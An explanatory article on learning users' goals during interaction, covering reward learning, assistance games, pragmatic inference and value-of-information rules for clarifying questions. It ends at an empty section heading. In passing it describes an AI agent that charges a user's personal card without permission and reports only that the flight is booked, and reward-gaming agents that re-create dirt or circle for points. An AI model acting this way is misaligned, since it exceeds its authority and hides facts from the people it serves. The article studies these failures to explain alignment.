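# Aligning AI systems with what people want through repeated interaction and clarifying questions

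## What does it mean for an AI system to do what a person wants?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave in ways that people intend or would approve of. Much of the work on it concerns training, in which a developer collects human judgements, adjusts a model until it fits them, and releases it. A system that plans, designs or carries out work for a user faces a further difficulty after release, because the user rarely tells it everything that matters. The system can fill the gaps by guessing. It can also estimate the user's goal, revise that estimate as the two work together, and ask when it is unsure.

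Suppose a homeowner types "make the kitchen brighter" to a design assistant. At least four things could count as doing what the homeowner wants.

The easiest standard for an AI system to meet is to do what a person literally asks. If someone asks for a brighter kitchen, a floodlight over the sink meets this standard. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls this alignment with instructions and gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for.

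The intention is the outcome the user has in mind when speaking. Here, the homeowner may want enough light to chop onions at seven in the evening, at a reasonable price and with the walls left intact. Gabriel suggests that an assistant may need a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture behind it, to understand what a speaker leaves implied. An intention can also be mistaken, as when the homeowner is set on glossy white tiles that will cause glare.

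The user's judgement on seeing the result is a separate standard, because people change their minds once they see what they asked for. Someone who asked for white cabinets, for example, may find that they look too clinical. This judgement resembles what economists call revealed preference, the preference that a person's behaviour shows, and it is practical to use because an assistant can observe it. But Gabriel's objections to revealed preference also apply here. People choose things that harm them, and people who have had little learn not to ask for more. Their choices are also not a reliable guide to situations they have never faced.

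Values are the standards a person uses to judge outcomes, such as thrift or a reluctance to throw out cabinets that a grandfather built. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) presents values as an appealing target because they are supposed to be what people really care about, whereas preferences depend on how people currently understand their options, and goals are often strategies for serving some value. Gabriel uses the word in a moral sense, to mean what the system ought to do as an individual or a society defines it. In that sense, a lamp that shines into the neighbour's bedroom fails even if the homeowner loves it. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about values but a poor substitute for them. Values can shift over time, which makes them harder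 to learn than the goal of one task.

Most methods for aligning a system during use try to do what the user intends, and treat the user's judgements as evidence of that intention. This is probably the right goal for a kitchen.

### Why one instruction rarely settles the matter

When people ask for something, they leave out what they take for granted. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a request underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but incompatible responses remain possible. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising on trips, and writing product descriptions), wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and checked how often language models met the other half anyway. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7%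 for formatting requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as a warning about the weather.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones guessed more, so current rates are probably higher. Their weakness with conditional requirements still matters, because people also tend to forget these when writing a request. Writing down every requirement has a drawback too, since the models followed stated requirements less reliably as the prompts grew longer, with drops of up to 19%.

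People also misstate their goals, often by naming something easy to measure. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's standard textbook, warned that a clever cleaning agent scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up will bring in a load of dirt each morning. In *Intelligent Agents*, the corresponding chapter of a later edition, a robot vacuum with the same score cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again. The chapter instead awards a point for each clean square at each moment, perhaps with a penalty for noise and electricity. The designer should measure the state of the world they want rather than prescribe the robot's behaviour.

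Even the repaired score is flawed. A robot that does a mediocre job all day can earn the same average as one that cleans energetically and takes long breaks, and the score doesn't show which is better. "Average light level in the kitchen" has the same flaw, since a blindingly bright table and a dark stove can average out to a good level. The problem also occurs in practice. Gabriel describes a game-playing agent, trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, that went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

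A person may also not have formed a detailed goal yet. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a personal essay with "maybe a unique tone." The assistant asks what kind, and the user has no idea. After seeing one draft that is too intimate and another that is too distant, the user realizes that the essay should be revealing but restrained. The paper models this as a tree of wishes running from vague to specific. A user can express only the wishes they have already discovered, and they discover a more specific one when the assistant shows an example of it or names it directly.

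When they instructed a Llama model to help simulated users discover their intent, it mostly asked open questions, and the share of wishes it uncovered on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. This is partly because they designed the simulated users to be unable to answer such questions. Their study with 75 real participants is better evidence that the problem exists outside the simulator. People were more satisfied and finished sooner with a model trained to offer options when the goal was unclear. In the kitchen example, showing the person three sketches may help more than asking what they mean by "brighter".

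### Goals as numbers, and beliefs about them

To reason about an unknown goal, researchers write it as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A reward function for the kitchen might add up light on the worktop, daylight and savings, each multiplied by a weight. The weights, called reward parameters and written θ, describe how much this homeowner cares about each of these, and the assistant does not know them.

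The assistant can have a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible goal. Suppose it considers only two goals, an airier room by day (60%) and better light on the worktop after dark (40%). It shows the homeowner two sketches, one with pale walls and a larger window and the other with strip lights under the cabinets, and the homeowner picks the strip lights. The assistant then revises its belief by Bayesian updating. It multiplies each goal's probability by how likely the homeowner would be to pick the strip lights if that goal were the true one, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

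"How likely that pick would be" requires a human model, an assumption about how a user's behaviour depends on the user's goal. The usual choice is the noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational model, in which people tend to pick the better option and do so more reliably when the difference is large. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build their account of learning from people on it. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing option $c$ from a set $C$ is

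$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward of the option and $\beta$ measures how reliable the chooser is. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the chooser almost never errs.

Let the sketch that suits the goal be worth 2 and the other 0, with $\beta = 1$. A homeowner who wants worktop light then picks the strip lights with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, about 0.88, and one who wants an airy room picks them with probability 0.12. The updated belief in worktop light is

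$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.88}{0.4 \times 0.88 + 0.6 \times 0.12} \approx 0.83$$

One click raised the assistant's confidence from 40% to 83%. If the assistant had assumed that the person chooses less carefully, with $\beta = 0.5$, the same click would have raised it only to 64%, so the conclusion depends on the assistant's model of how the person chooses as well as on the evidence.

That dependence is a weakness because real errors are often systematic, while the formula describes random ones. A homeowner might, for example, always favour the sketch on the left. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if the model cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to recover the right reward from behaviour alone. The formula also leaves out the essay writer's problem, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) includes by treating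 the user as someone whose own estimate of the reward starts out wrong and gets closer to the truth with experience.

Reward learning means inferring a person's reward function from what the person does or says. Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of behaviour can be treated as a choice among things the person could have done. If the homeowner drags a lamp to the left, the alternatives are all the other places it could have gone. If the homeowner shuts the program down while it is ordering paint, the alternative was to let it carry on, so the assistant should infer that stopping there was better than finishing the plan. The state of the room is also evidence, since someone chose to keep the old cabinets polished. The evidence is seldom conclusive. The homeowner might have picked the strip lights to light the worktop, but also because of a tight budget or a dislike of pale walls. Gabriel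 notes that any observed behaviour would be the best choice under many different reward functions.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models step-by-step choice when part of the situation is hidden. The assistant can see the room and the budget but not θ. At each step it acts, observes something and updates its belief, and a solution to the POMDP gives the best action for every belief it might hold. Some actions don't change the kitchen, such as showing two sketches or asking a clarifying question, which is meant to find out which of several possible goals the user has. They can still be the best move because they improve later choices, much as *Intelligent Agents* counts looking both ways as part of crossing the road rationally. Most problems of realistic size are too hard to solve exactly, so working systems use approximate solutions. Assistance games add a second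 player, the user, who knows θ.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of reward learning in language models. As Lambert describes it, developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. In the standard set-up, each training episode is one prompt and one reply, and the reply has no effect on the next prompt. For example, raters might compare two redesigns of a stranger's kitchen. The trained model will lean towards what such raters like, which is a sensible starting guess about what this homeowner wants but includes little about their own preferences.

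### Stating, acting, judging, revising

A user and an assistant work in a cycle in which the user states a goal, the assistant acts on it, the user judges the result, and one or both of them revise. In the terms above, the assistant forms its first belief from the request and its general knowledge, then uses each judgement as evidence to update that belief.

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) divides the agreement that this cycle needs into three parts. Its example is a programmer who asks for a to-do app. Specification alignment is agreement on what to do. Before writing anything, the assistant might say that it plans an app in JavaScript and HTML in which users can add and delete items. Process alignment is agreement on how to do it, such as which libraries and coding style to use. Evaluation alignment means helping the user check whether the result meets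 the goal and, in a more demanding version, understand it. The homeowner's assistant could restate the request as "more light on the worktop after dark, no building work," say which electrician it would hire, and show the finished room on a December evening instead of at noon.

An AI system can understand a task and still carry it out in a way the person didn't authorize. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that must book a conference flight and finds that the company's payment account has expired. It charges the user's saved personal card and reports only that the flight is booked. The flight is suitable, so the agent understood the task, but its permission to book didn't extend to deciding who pays. The report also doesn't mention the card, so the user can't spot the problem.

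An AI system does not always have to agree with a person on exactly what they want before it acts. Terry and colleagues point out that acting early can save effort if the result is close enough that correcting it takes no more work than perfecting the request. They make an exception for actions that are costly, unsafe or impossible to undo. For example, several wrong pictures of a new kitchen window do almost no harm, but a wrongly cut hole in the wall does.

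### Two kinds of iteration

Researchers use "iterative" for two different processes. The first happens within a task, where one user and one assistant keep interacting until the result is what the user wants. The underlying model normally stays the same, while the conversation and the assistant's estimate of the user's goal change. The second happens across versions of a model, as developers gather feedback from many people, retrain the model and release a new version. This reference is mainly about iteration within a task.

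Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) draw a similar contrast between two objectives in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*. Standard training maximises the expected reward of a single output. They propose maximising the total reward over a whole interaction, where the reward at each step depends on what the user does, what the assistant does and everything that came before. Under their objective, a clarifying question that mildly annoys the homeowner today can be worth asking because it prevents three wrong designs later. They offer an argument and a research agenda, drawn partly from a workshop of 70 researchers, and measuring such a reward in practice is still an open problem.

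Retraining can change model behavior that users and developers had settled on. When Yang and colleagues moved their prompts from the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to the August version, the model became 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt had not asked for it. Anyone who had relied on this without specifying it in the prompt would have had to notice the change and start asking for it.

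Memory falls between the two processes, since it carries one user's answers from task to task without retraining anything. Long and Chilton describe a traveller who accepts a less convenient airport to save 100 dollars. If the agent stores that trade-off and the traveller keeps clicking "accept," it can become the default even for later trips when a short journey to the airport matters more. They suggest that the agent ask whether to keep the rule.

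## How can a system learn a person's goal while working with them?

One way to learn what people want is to watch what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of someone's behaviour, assumes it is close to optimal, and infers a reward function that would explain it. An assistant that watched the homeowner cook for a week might notice that they carry the chopping board to the window every evening, and infer that they care about light on the worktop.

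*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in using IRL to align a robot with its user. One is that the robot would adopt the user's reward function as its own. If it learned from someone's morning behaviour that they want coffee, it would want coffee for itself instead of wanting to get it for them. This is easy to fix. The robot's objective should always be to get the user what they want, and what it learns should change only its estimate of what that is.

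The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL treats the user as an expert who works alone while the robot watches. It doesn't allow the user to teach, or the robot to ask questions and practice. Someone who makes coffee efficiently teaches an onlooker very little. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is. A good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup, even if the first few turn out badly.

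### Two players, one reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore modelled the user and the assistant as two players in one game. Both receive the user's reward, but only the user knows the reward function. They called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and later work mostly calls it an assistance game. With H for the human and R for the robot, the game is

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

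- $S$ is the set of world states, such as all the ways the kitchen could look.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next if the two take these actions in state $s$.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. The true θ stays fixed, and only the human observes it.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward that both players receive.
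- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the prior, the probability of each starting state and each θ. Both players know it.
- $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The lower it is, the less later rewards count.

At every step both players see the current state, act, and see what the other did. The robot can base its choices on the states and actions it has seen but not on the rewards, so it can't use the rewards to work out θ. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. Fern and colleagues had proposed a similar model in 2014, but they treated the user as part of the environment, so the user in their model has no reason to teach the robot.

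The definition assumes that the user already knows θ. *The assistive multi-armed bandit* drops this assumption. A person plays a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and gradually learns which is best, while the robot sees which machines the person plays but not what they pay. A person who does better alone is not always easier to help, because the robot must also be able to tell from their choices what they have learned. A deeper objection, which matters most for values, is that people may not have a fixed θ at all.

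### Why the belief is enough

Games in which two players have different information are usually extremely hard to solve. Each player has to plan for everything the other might have seen, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially as the game goes on. General algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time.

An assistance game is easier because the user's goal, θ, is the only thing hidden from either player. The user knows θ from the start, and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker. This decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees the kitchen and every move in it but doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the assistant what to do and gives the user a decision rule, such as "pick the strip lights if you want a brighter worktop, and the pale walls if you want an airier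 room." The user applies the rule to their own goal. The coordinator sees the choice and updates the probability of each goal.

A hidden state in this POMDP is a world state paired with a value of θ, so there are only $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ of them. The theorem is that for any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. So in some optimal pair, the assistant's choices depend only on the current state and its belief about θ, and it doesn't need to remember the individual clicks. If two different conversations leave it with the same kitchen and the same 83% belief in worktop light, the same next move is best after both.

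The coordinator is hypothetical, since it would have to program the homeowner as well as the assistant. The theorem describes the best the two could do if they agreed on their policies before the homeowner learned θ.

The reduced problem can still be very large. A decision rule assigns a human action to every possible θ, so there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules, and the coordinator has $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}|A^R|$ options at each step. In a cooking game with six possible recipes, where each player can add one of two ingredients or do nothing, the coordinator has $3^6 \times 3 = 2{,}187$ options per step.

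Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut this to three. A Bellman update is the step in which a planner computes the value of acting now from the values of the situations that could follow. A planner that works backwards from the end of the task already knows how the assistant would respond to anything the user might do. For each θ it can therefore calculate the user's best action directly and ignore all the other decision rules:

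$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

Here $s$ includes θ, and $\sigma$ is a plan in which the assistant takes action $a^R$ now and then follows the plan $v(a^H)$, which depends on the user's action $a^H$. $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ is the value of $\sigma$. The maximum over $a^H$ replaces the search through decision rules. Malik and colleagues proved that this change still gives an optimal policy and reduces the computation in each planning step by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$.

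On the cooking game with three recipes, the new method cut the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.3 seconds for six. These problems are still tiny, as were other assistance games before 2025, which had around ten possible goals or fewer according to *AssistanceZero* (2025). That paper uses approximate methods on a building task with about $10^{400}$ possible goals.

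### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small example to show that a user can make a mistake by behaving like an expert working alone. The user wants office supplies and values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The assistant doesn't know θ at the start and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The user goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

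The assistant learns nothing more once its turn comes, so its best move is to act as if θ equaled the average of its belief. A user working alone would make two of whichever item they value more, and would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. If the assistant sees such a user make two staples, it concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples.

Now take a user with θ = 0.49, who likes staples very slightly more.

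| User makes | Worth | Assistant then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02 on the first move, the user gains 4.10 on the second. The same reasoning gives the full range of users who should do this. One of each leads to a total of 1 + 50 = 51 whatever θ is. Two paperclips lead to 90 more, for a total of 92θ, and two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ). One of each is best when

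$$51 \ge 92\theta \quad \text{and} \quad 51 \ge 92(1-\theta), \quad \text{that is,} \quad \tfrac{41}{92} \le \theta \le \tfrac{51}{92}$$

or roughly from 0.446 to 0.554. An assistant that knows the user is doing this will spread its belief evenly over that range, with an average of 0.5. Fifty of each is then worth 50 and 90 of one kind only 45, so it makes 50 of each.

Teaching works even if the assistant wrongly assumes that the user is an expert acting alone. The assistant will take one of each to mean that θ is exactly 0.5 and will still make 50 of each. The user does better by not acting as the assistant assumes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to do this.

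The overall gain here is small because only about 11% of users fall in the range. The average total over all users rises from 69 to about 69.3. The paper's simulated navigation task is more instructive. An expert demonstrator drove straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. A demonstrator that chose its route to be informative visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters, the robot consistently did better after the informative route. But that demonstrator was an algorithm that knew exactly how the robot would learn from it, and most homeowners don't know their software that well.

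The robot also did best when it expected the demonstrator to be somewhat unreliable, meaning a middling value of β from the previous section. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, too many goals would have led to the same route.

### Why nobody has to reward asking

Players in an assistance game teach, learn and ask questions because they want the same result and one of them lacks information, not because they are rewarded for these behaviours themselves. The user's reward depends on what the assistant does next, so using a move to inform the assistant can be worthwhile. The assistant can also benefit from using a move to learn about θ, since its reward depends on θ.

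If the office-supplies assistant had to act without seeing the user make anything, its average estimate of θ would be 0.5, so it would make 50 of each, worth 50. If it knew θ exactly, its expected reward would be about 67.8. An assistant that maximises the user's reward would therefore ask any question that revealed θ, as long as asking reduced that reward by less than 17.8. It would do this without being told that questions are good.

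Similar behaviour can appear when neural networks learn the game by trial and error. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) put two agents, a principal and an assistant, on a grid with two kinds of object. Both agents received +1 for collecting an object of the target kind and −1 for the other, but only the principal was told which kind was the target. The pair scored higher than the principal alone, and when moving carried a penalty, the assistant earned more of the reward than the principal did. In other experiments in the paper, the agents learned to seek information and answer questions.

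### Learning the reward first, or learning while acting

RLHF, like many other methods, separates learning the reward from acting on it. Shah and colleagues argued against this separation in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). The part of the system that acts treats the learned reward as settled, so it never chooses an action to learn more about the reward or delays a decision until the person answers a question. In an assistance game, a single policy both learns about the reward and acts on it.

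The main example in "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning" is a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is busy and can't yet say which filling they want. Every pie needs a crust, so the robot should make the crust now and leave the filling until it can ask. A system that has to finish learning before it acts would do nothing until the person was free, and one that optimised its current best guess might put in the wrong fruit. In another example, the robot might find worms in the apples it is using, and it doesn't know whether the person wants bad apples in the compost or in the bin. It asks only if it finds a worm. A system that had to learn the whole reward function in advance would need to ask about worms every time, and about everything else that might go wrong.

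Shah and colleagues also showed that learning a reward first is a special case of assistance, in which the user and the assistant only communicate in one phase and only act in the next. The best assistant therefore does at least as well as the best system with separate phases, as long as its model of the user is right. But fitting a reward model once and then optimising it is much easier than planning over every belief the assistant might hold, which helps explain why developers kept using separate phases. Shah and colleagues supported their argument with small simulated kitchens, where exact planning takes little computation.

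*AssistanceZero* extends the criticism to autocomplete tools for programmers, which predict what the user would type next. A good collaborator instead complements the user's work. For example, a homeowner painting one wall doesn't want an assistant to start on the same wall.

### When each side reads the other

If someone says "I ate some of the biscuits," most listeners conclude that some are left, because a speaker who had eaten them all would have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation. The listener considers what the speaker could have said instead and why they didn't.

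Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, applied this idea to assistance games. Their user is pedagogic, choosing actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. Their robot is pragmatic, and interprets the actions as the choices of someone who is doing that. This threatens to go on for ever, with the user reasoning about the robot's reasoning about the user. They avoided the regress by looking for a pair of behaviours in which each is consistent with the other. The user chooses action $a_H$ with probability

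$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)}$$

and the robot revises its belief $b$ by Bayesian updating. This is the noisily rational model from the previous section with one important change. $Q$ is the long-run value for the team, and it depends on $b$, so an action that corrects the robot's mistaken belief counts as a good action. The researchers solved the two rules together, working backwards from the end of the task.

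In their cooking example, the user wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On the second turn she does nothing. A robot that reads this literally, as the behaviour of someone who assumes the robot knows the recipe, fails to work out what she wants. Given exactly the same user actions, the pragmatic robot reasons that a user who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so this one probably wants soup, and the meal comes out right.

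With four recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic robot and pedagogic user made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for standard IRL. With β = 1, the figures were 29% and 24%, so the method helps little when the user's choices are mostly noise. All four figures come from calculations in which the simulated user follows the model the robot assumes.

Malik and colleagues tested what happens when a system wrongly assumes that users are acting to teach it their goal. When simulated users did teach, the user and system succeeded more than 90% of the time, even if the users were noisy. When users acted as if they were alone, success fell to about 70% for perfectly rational users and about 40% for noisy ones. The system's success therefore depends heavily on whether real people teach. A small pilot suggested that they do when working with a robot, but Malik and colleagues called it very preliminary.

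Another difficulty is that several conventions can be consistent at once. Fisac and colleagues imagine a user with a red button and a blue button who wants the robot to fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing red for the red object works, but so does pressing red for the blue one, as long as both sides expect it. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, though the equations give no reason to prefer it.

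### Two results from July 2026

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* whether a user and an assistant can learn to work together when nobody has programmed them as a pair. The game repeats for T rounds. In each round, the user sees a new θ, which represents their preferences, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preferences can change from round to round, but not in reaction to what the players do. Unlike in the 2016 definition, the assistant sees the reward, as if the homeowner in the kitchen example gave every result an honest score.

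They measure success by assistance regret, the gap between what the pair earned and a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight:

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H^*, \pi_A^*} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^*, \pi_A^*; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

For α = 1 − 1/e, about 63%, they give efficient algorithms for both players whose regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. This is slower than T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and the pair eventually earns at least about 63% of the best possible reward. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

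The method works because the two sides learn at different speeds. The user's algorithm plans as if it controlled both players, and it rarely changes its plan. The assistant runs a separate learner for each action the user can take, and adapts quickly whenever the plan changes. If the two also agree in advance on a code for announcing a new plan through a sequence of the user's actions, regret grows only as about $\sqrt{T}$.

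The guarantee applies to a setting very different from one homeowner redesigning one kitchen. The regret bound also grows with the number of actions, though the researchers say this part of the bound may be loose. With ten actions on each side, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the $T^{3/4}$ bound exceeds the total possible reward until about 100 million rounds have passed. Actual learning may be much faster. The assumption that the user also follows a prescribed algorithm is harder to accept. The paper leaves open the case in which one preference stays fixed over a long task, which is closer to redesigning a kitchen.

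Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, took the opposite approach and looked for games in which a single action by the user is enough to reveal their goal. In their example, a user and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the L needs one at the side and one on top. The user places one block, then the robot places the other.

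A user who wants the wide shape and ignores the robot's uncertainty must place a block at the side. One who wants the L can start with either position, so they choose the side half the time. If the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is $b$, then after seeing a block at the side an IRL robot's belief is

$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b = 0.2$ this is only a third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the L. If the user starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side, which also completes the L. Whenever $b$ is below a third, the user can do nothing to get the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that the user's actions can't correct it. This is narrower than the question in the off-switch game of whether a robot lets someone shut it down.

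The user and the robot can solve the problem with one round of reasoning about each other. A user who wants the L sees that placing a block at the side would leave the robot slightly unsure, while placing it on top would remove all doubt, so they start on top. A block at the side then signals only the wide shape. A robot that works this out is certain of the goal after one move, whatever it believed before.

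Lazarski and Fisac proved that this procedure solves the whole game optimally under two conditions. Every goal must have at least one action that users with other goals would not choose, and signalling must carry no penalty for the user. They call such games action-separable. The proof also assumes that both players are perfectly rational in the limit. Checking the conditions takes time proportional to $|\Theta||A^H||A^R|$, about as long as solving the game with θ known. They tested the method computationally on the block example, not with people.

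The office-supplies game fails both conditions because the user with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 to send the signal, and three possible actions can't distinguish infinitely many values of θ. More generally, to distinguish every goal, the user needs at least as many actions as there are goals. Letting a user type a sentence gives them far more signals than a choice between two sketches, which can distinguish at most two kitchens.

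## When is a clarifying question worth asking?

In the office-supplies game, learning the user's goal before choosing improved the expected result by 17.8, so a question that revealed the goal was worth asking if asking it lowered the result by less than that. This improvement is called the value of information. Decision theorists developed the idea in the 1960s, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned it into a rule that a language model can apply during a conversation.

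Let $b$ be the assistant's belief and $U(\theta, a)$ the value of action $a$ when the user's goal is θ. If the assistant acts now, the best it can expect is

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

If it asks question $q$ first and hears answer $y$, its belief changes to $b_y$ and its best action is then worth $V(b_y)$. It doesn't know in advance which answer it will hear, so it averages over the possible ones:

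$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The assistant should ask a question $q$ if its value of information, $\mathrm{VoI}(q)$, is greater than $c$, the utility lost by asking. $\mathrm{VoI}(q)$ is the expected utility of acting with the answer, minus the expected utility of the best action available now.

Before subtracting any penalty for asking, the value of information can't be negative, because the assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it was going to do anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this. The expected value of any single action is a linear function of the assistant's belief, so the value of the best action is a convex function of that belief. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over the possible later beliefs is at least its value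 at the current belief. The proof requires that the assistant predict the user's answers correctly and that asking leave its options unchanged. The value of information is zero if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the user said.

### A worked example

Suppose the homeowner says "go ahead with the lights," and the assistant is 80% sure that they mean strip lights under the cabinets, with a 20% chance that they mean spotlights in the ceiling. Fitting the right lights is worth 10. Fitting the wrong ones is worth −40, because the electrician will have drilled into the wrong surface and must come back. Doing nothing is worth 0, and a question costs 1. If the homeowner always answers correctly, the two options compare as follows:

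- Acting now yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0.
- Asking first yields 10 − 1 = 9.

With confidence $p$ in its reading, the assistant does better by acting when

$$10p - 40(1-p) > 9, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.98$$

If the lights plug in, so that the wrong ones are worth −2, the condition becomes $10p - 2(1-p) > 9$, and the assistant needs only about 92% confidence. More generally, if the right reading gains $G$, the wrong one loses $L$, and asking loses $c$, acting is better than asking when the chance of being wrong is below $c/(G+L)$. The confidence the assistant needs therefore depends on the stakes and on how much the user minds being asked.

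People also misread questions and click the wrong button. Suppose the homeowner's answer is right 90% of the time, whichever lights they want.

| Answer | Chance of hearing it | Updated belief | Best move | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip lights | 74% | 97% strip lights | Fit strip lights | 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 6.4 |
| Spotlights | 26% | 69% spotlights | Do nothing | 0 |

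Asking still yields 6.4 − 1 = 5.4, compared with 0 for acting at once. The 5.4 depends on the assistant doing nothing after the surprising answer. If it fitted whatever lights the homeowner named, it would average only 4.

The assistant could also ask again. If the second answer is as reliable as the first and its errors are independent, asking again after "spotlights" is worth 4 more than giving up, which raises the value of the whole plan from 5.4 to 6.44. A rule that looks only one question ahead omits this benefit when deciding whether to ask at all. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limitation.

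### Why a fixed confidence threshold falls short

A simpler policy is to ask whenever confidence is below some fixed level. Microsoft's *Pattern 10A*, a guideline for designers of AI products, recommends choosing such a threshold and considering not interrupting the user when confidence is above it. But a threshold that suits plug-in lights will be too low for lights that need drilling, because a mistake there is harder to undo.

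Dong and colleagues tested the alternatives on two language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One task mixed two guessing games, in which naming the right animal earned 1 point and diagnosing the right disease earned 10. With Gemini, the best simpler policy depended on the penalty per question: a 90% confidence threshold at 0.01 or 0.02 points, always asking five questions at 0.05, a 50% threshold at 0.10, and never asking at 0.20. The value-of-information rule needed no such tuning and beat the best simpler policy at the three lowest penalties, by up to 1.36 points. Across all the tasks, models and penalties they compared, it matched or beat the best simpler policy in 18 of 20 cases.

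At the two highest penalties for asking, the rule scored 0.90 and 0.96 points below the best simpler policy. At 0.20, its score fell below zero, so never asking would have been better. With accurate estimates, the rule should not do worse on average than never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Its stated beliefs were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, and diseases accounted for most of the points.

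The experiments also made a simplifying assumption by giving every question the same penalty. A tenth question is usually more annoying than a first, and a question is less useful once the electrician has started work. The rule can use a more realistic penalty, but someone has to measure it first.

### Choosing among questions

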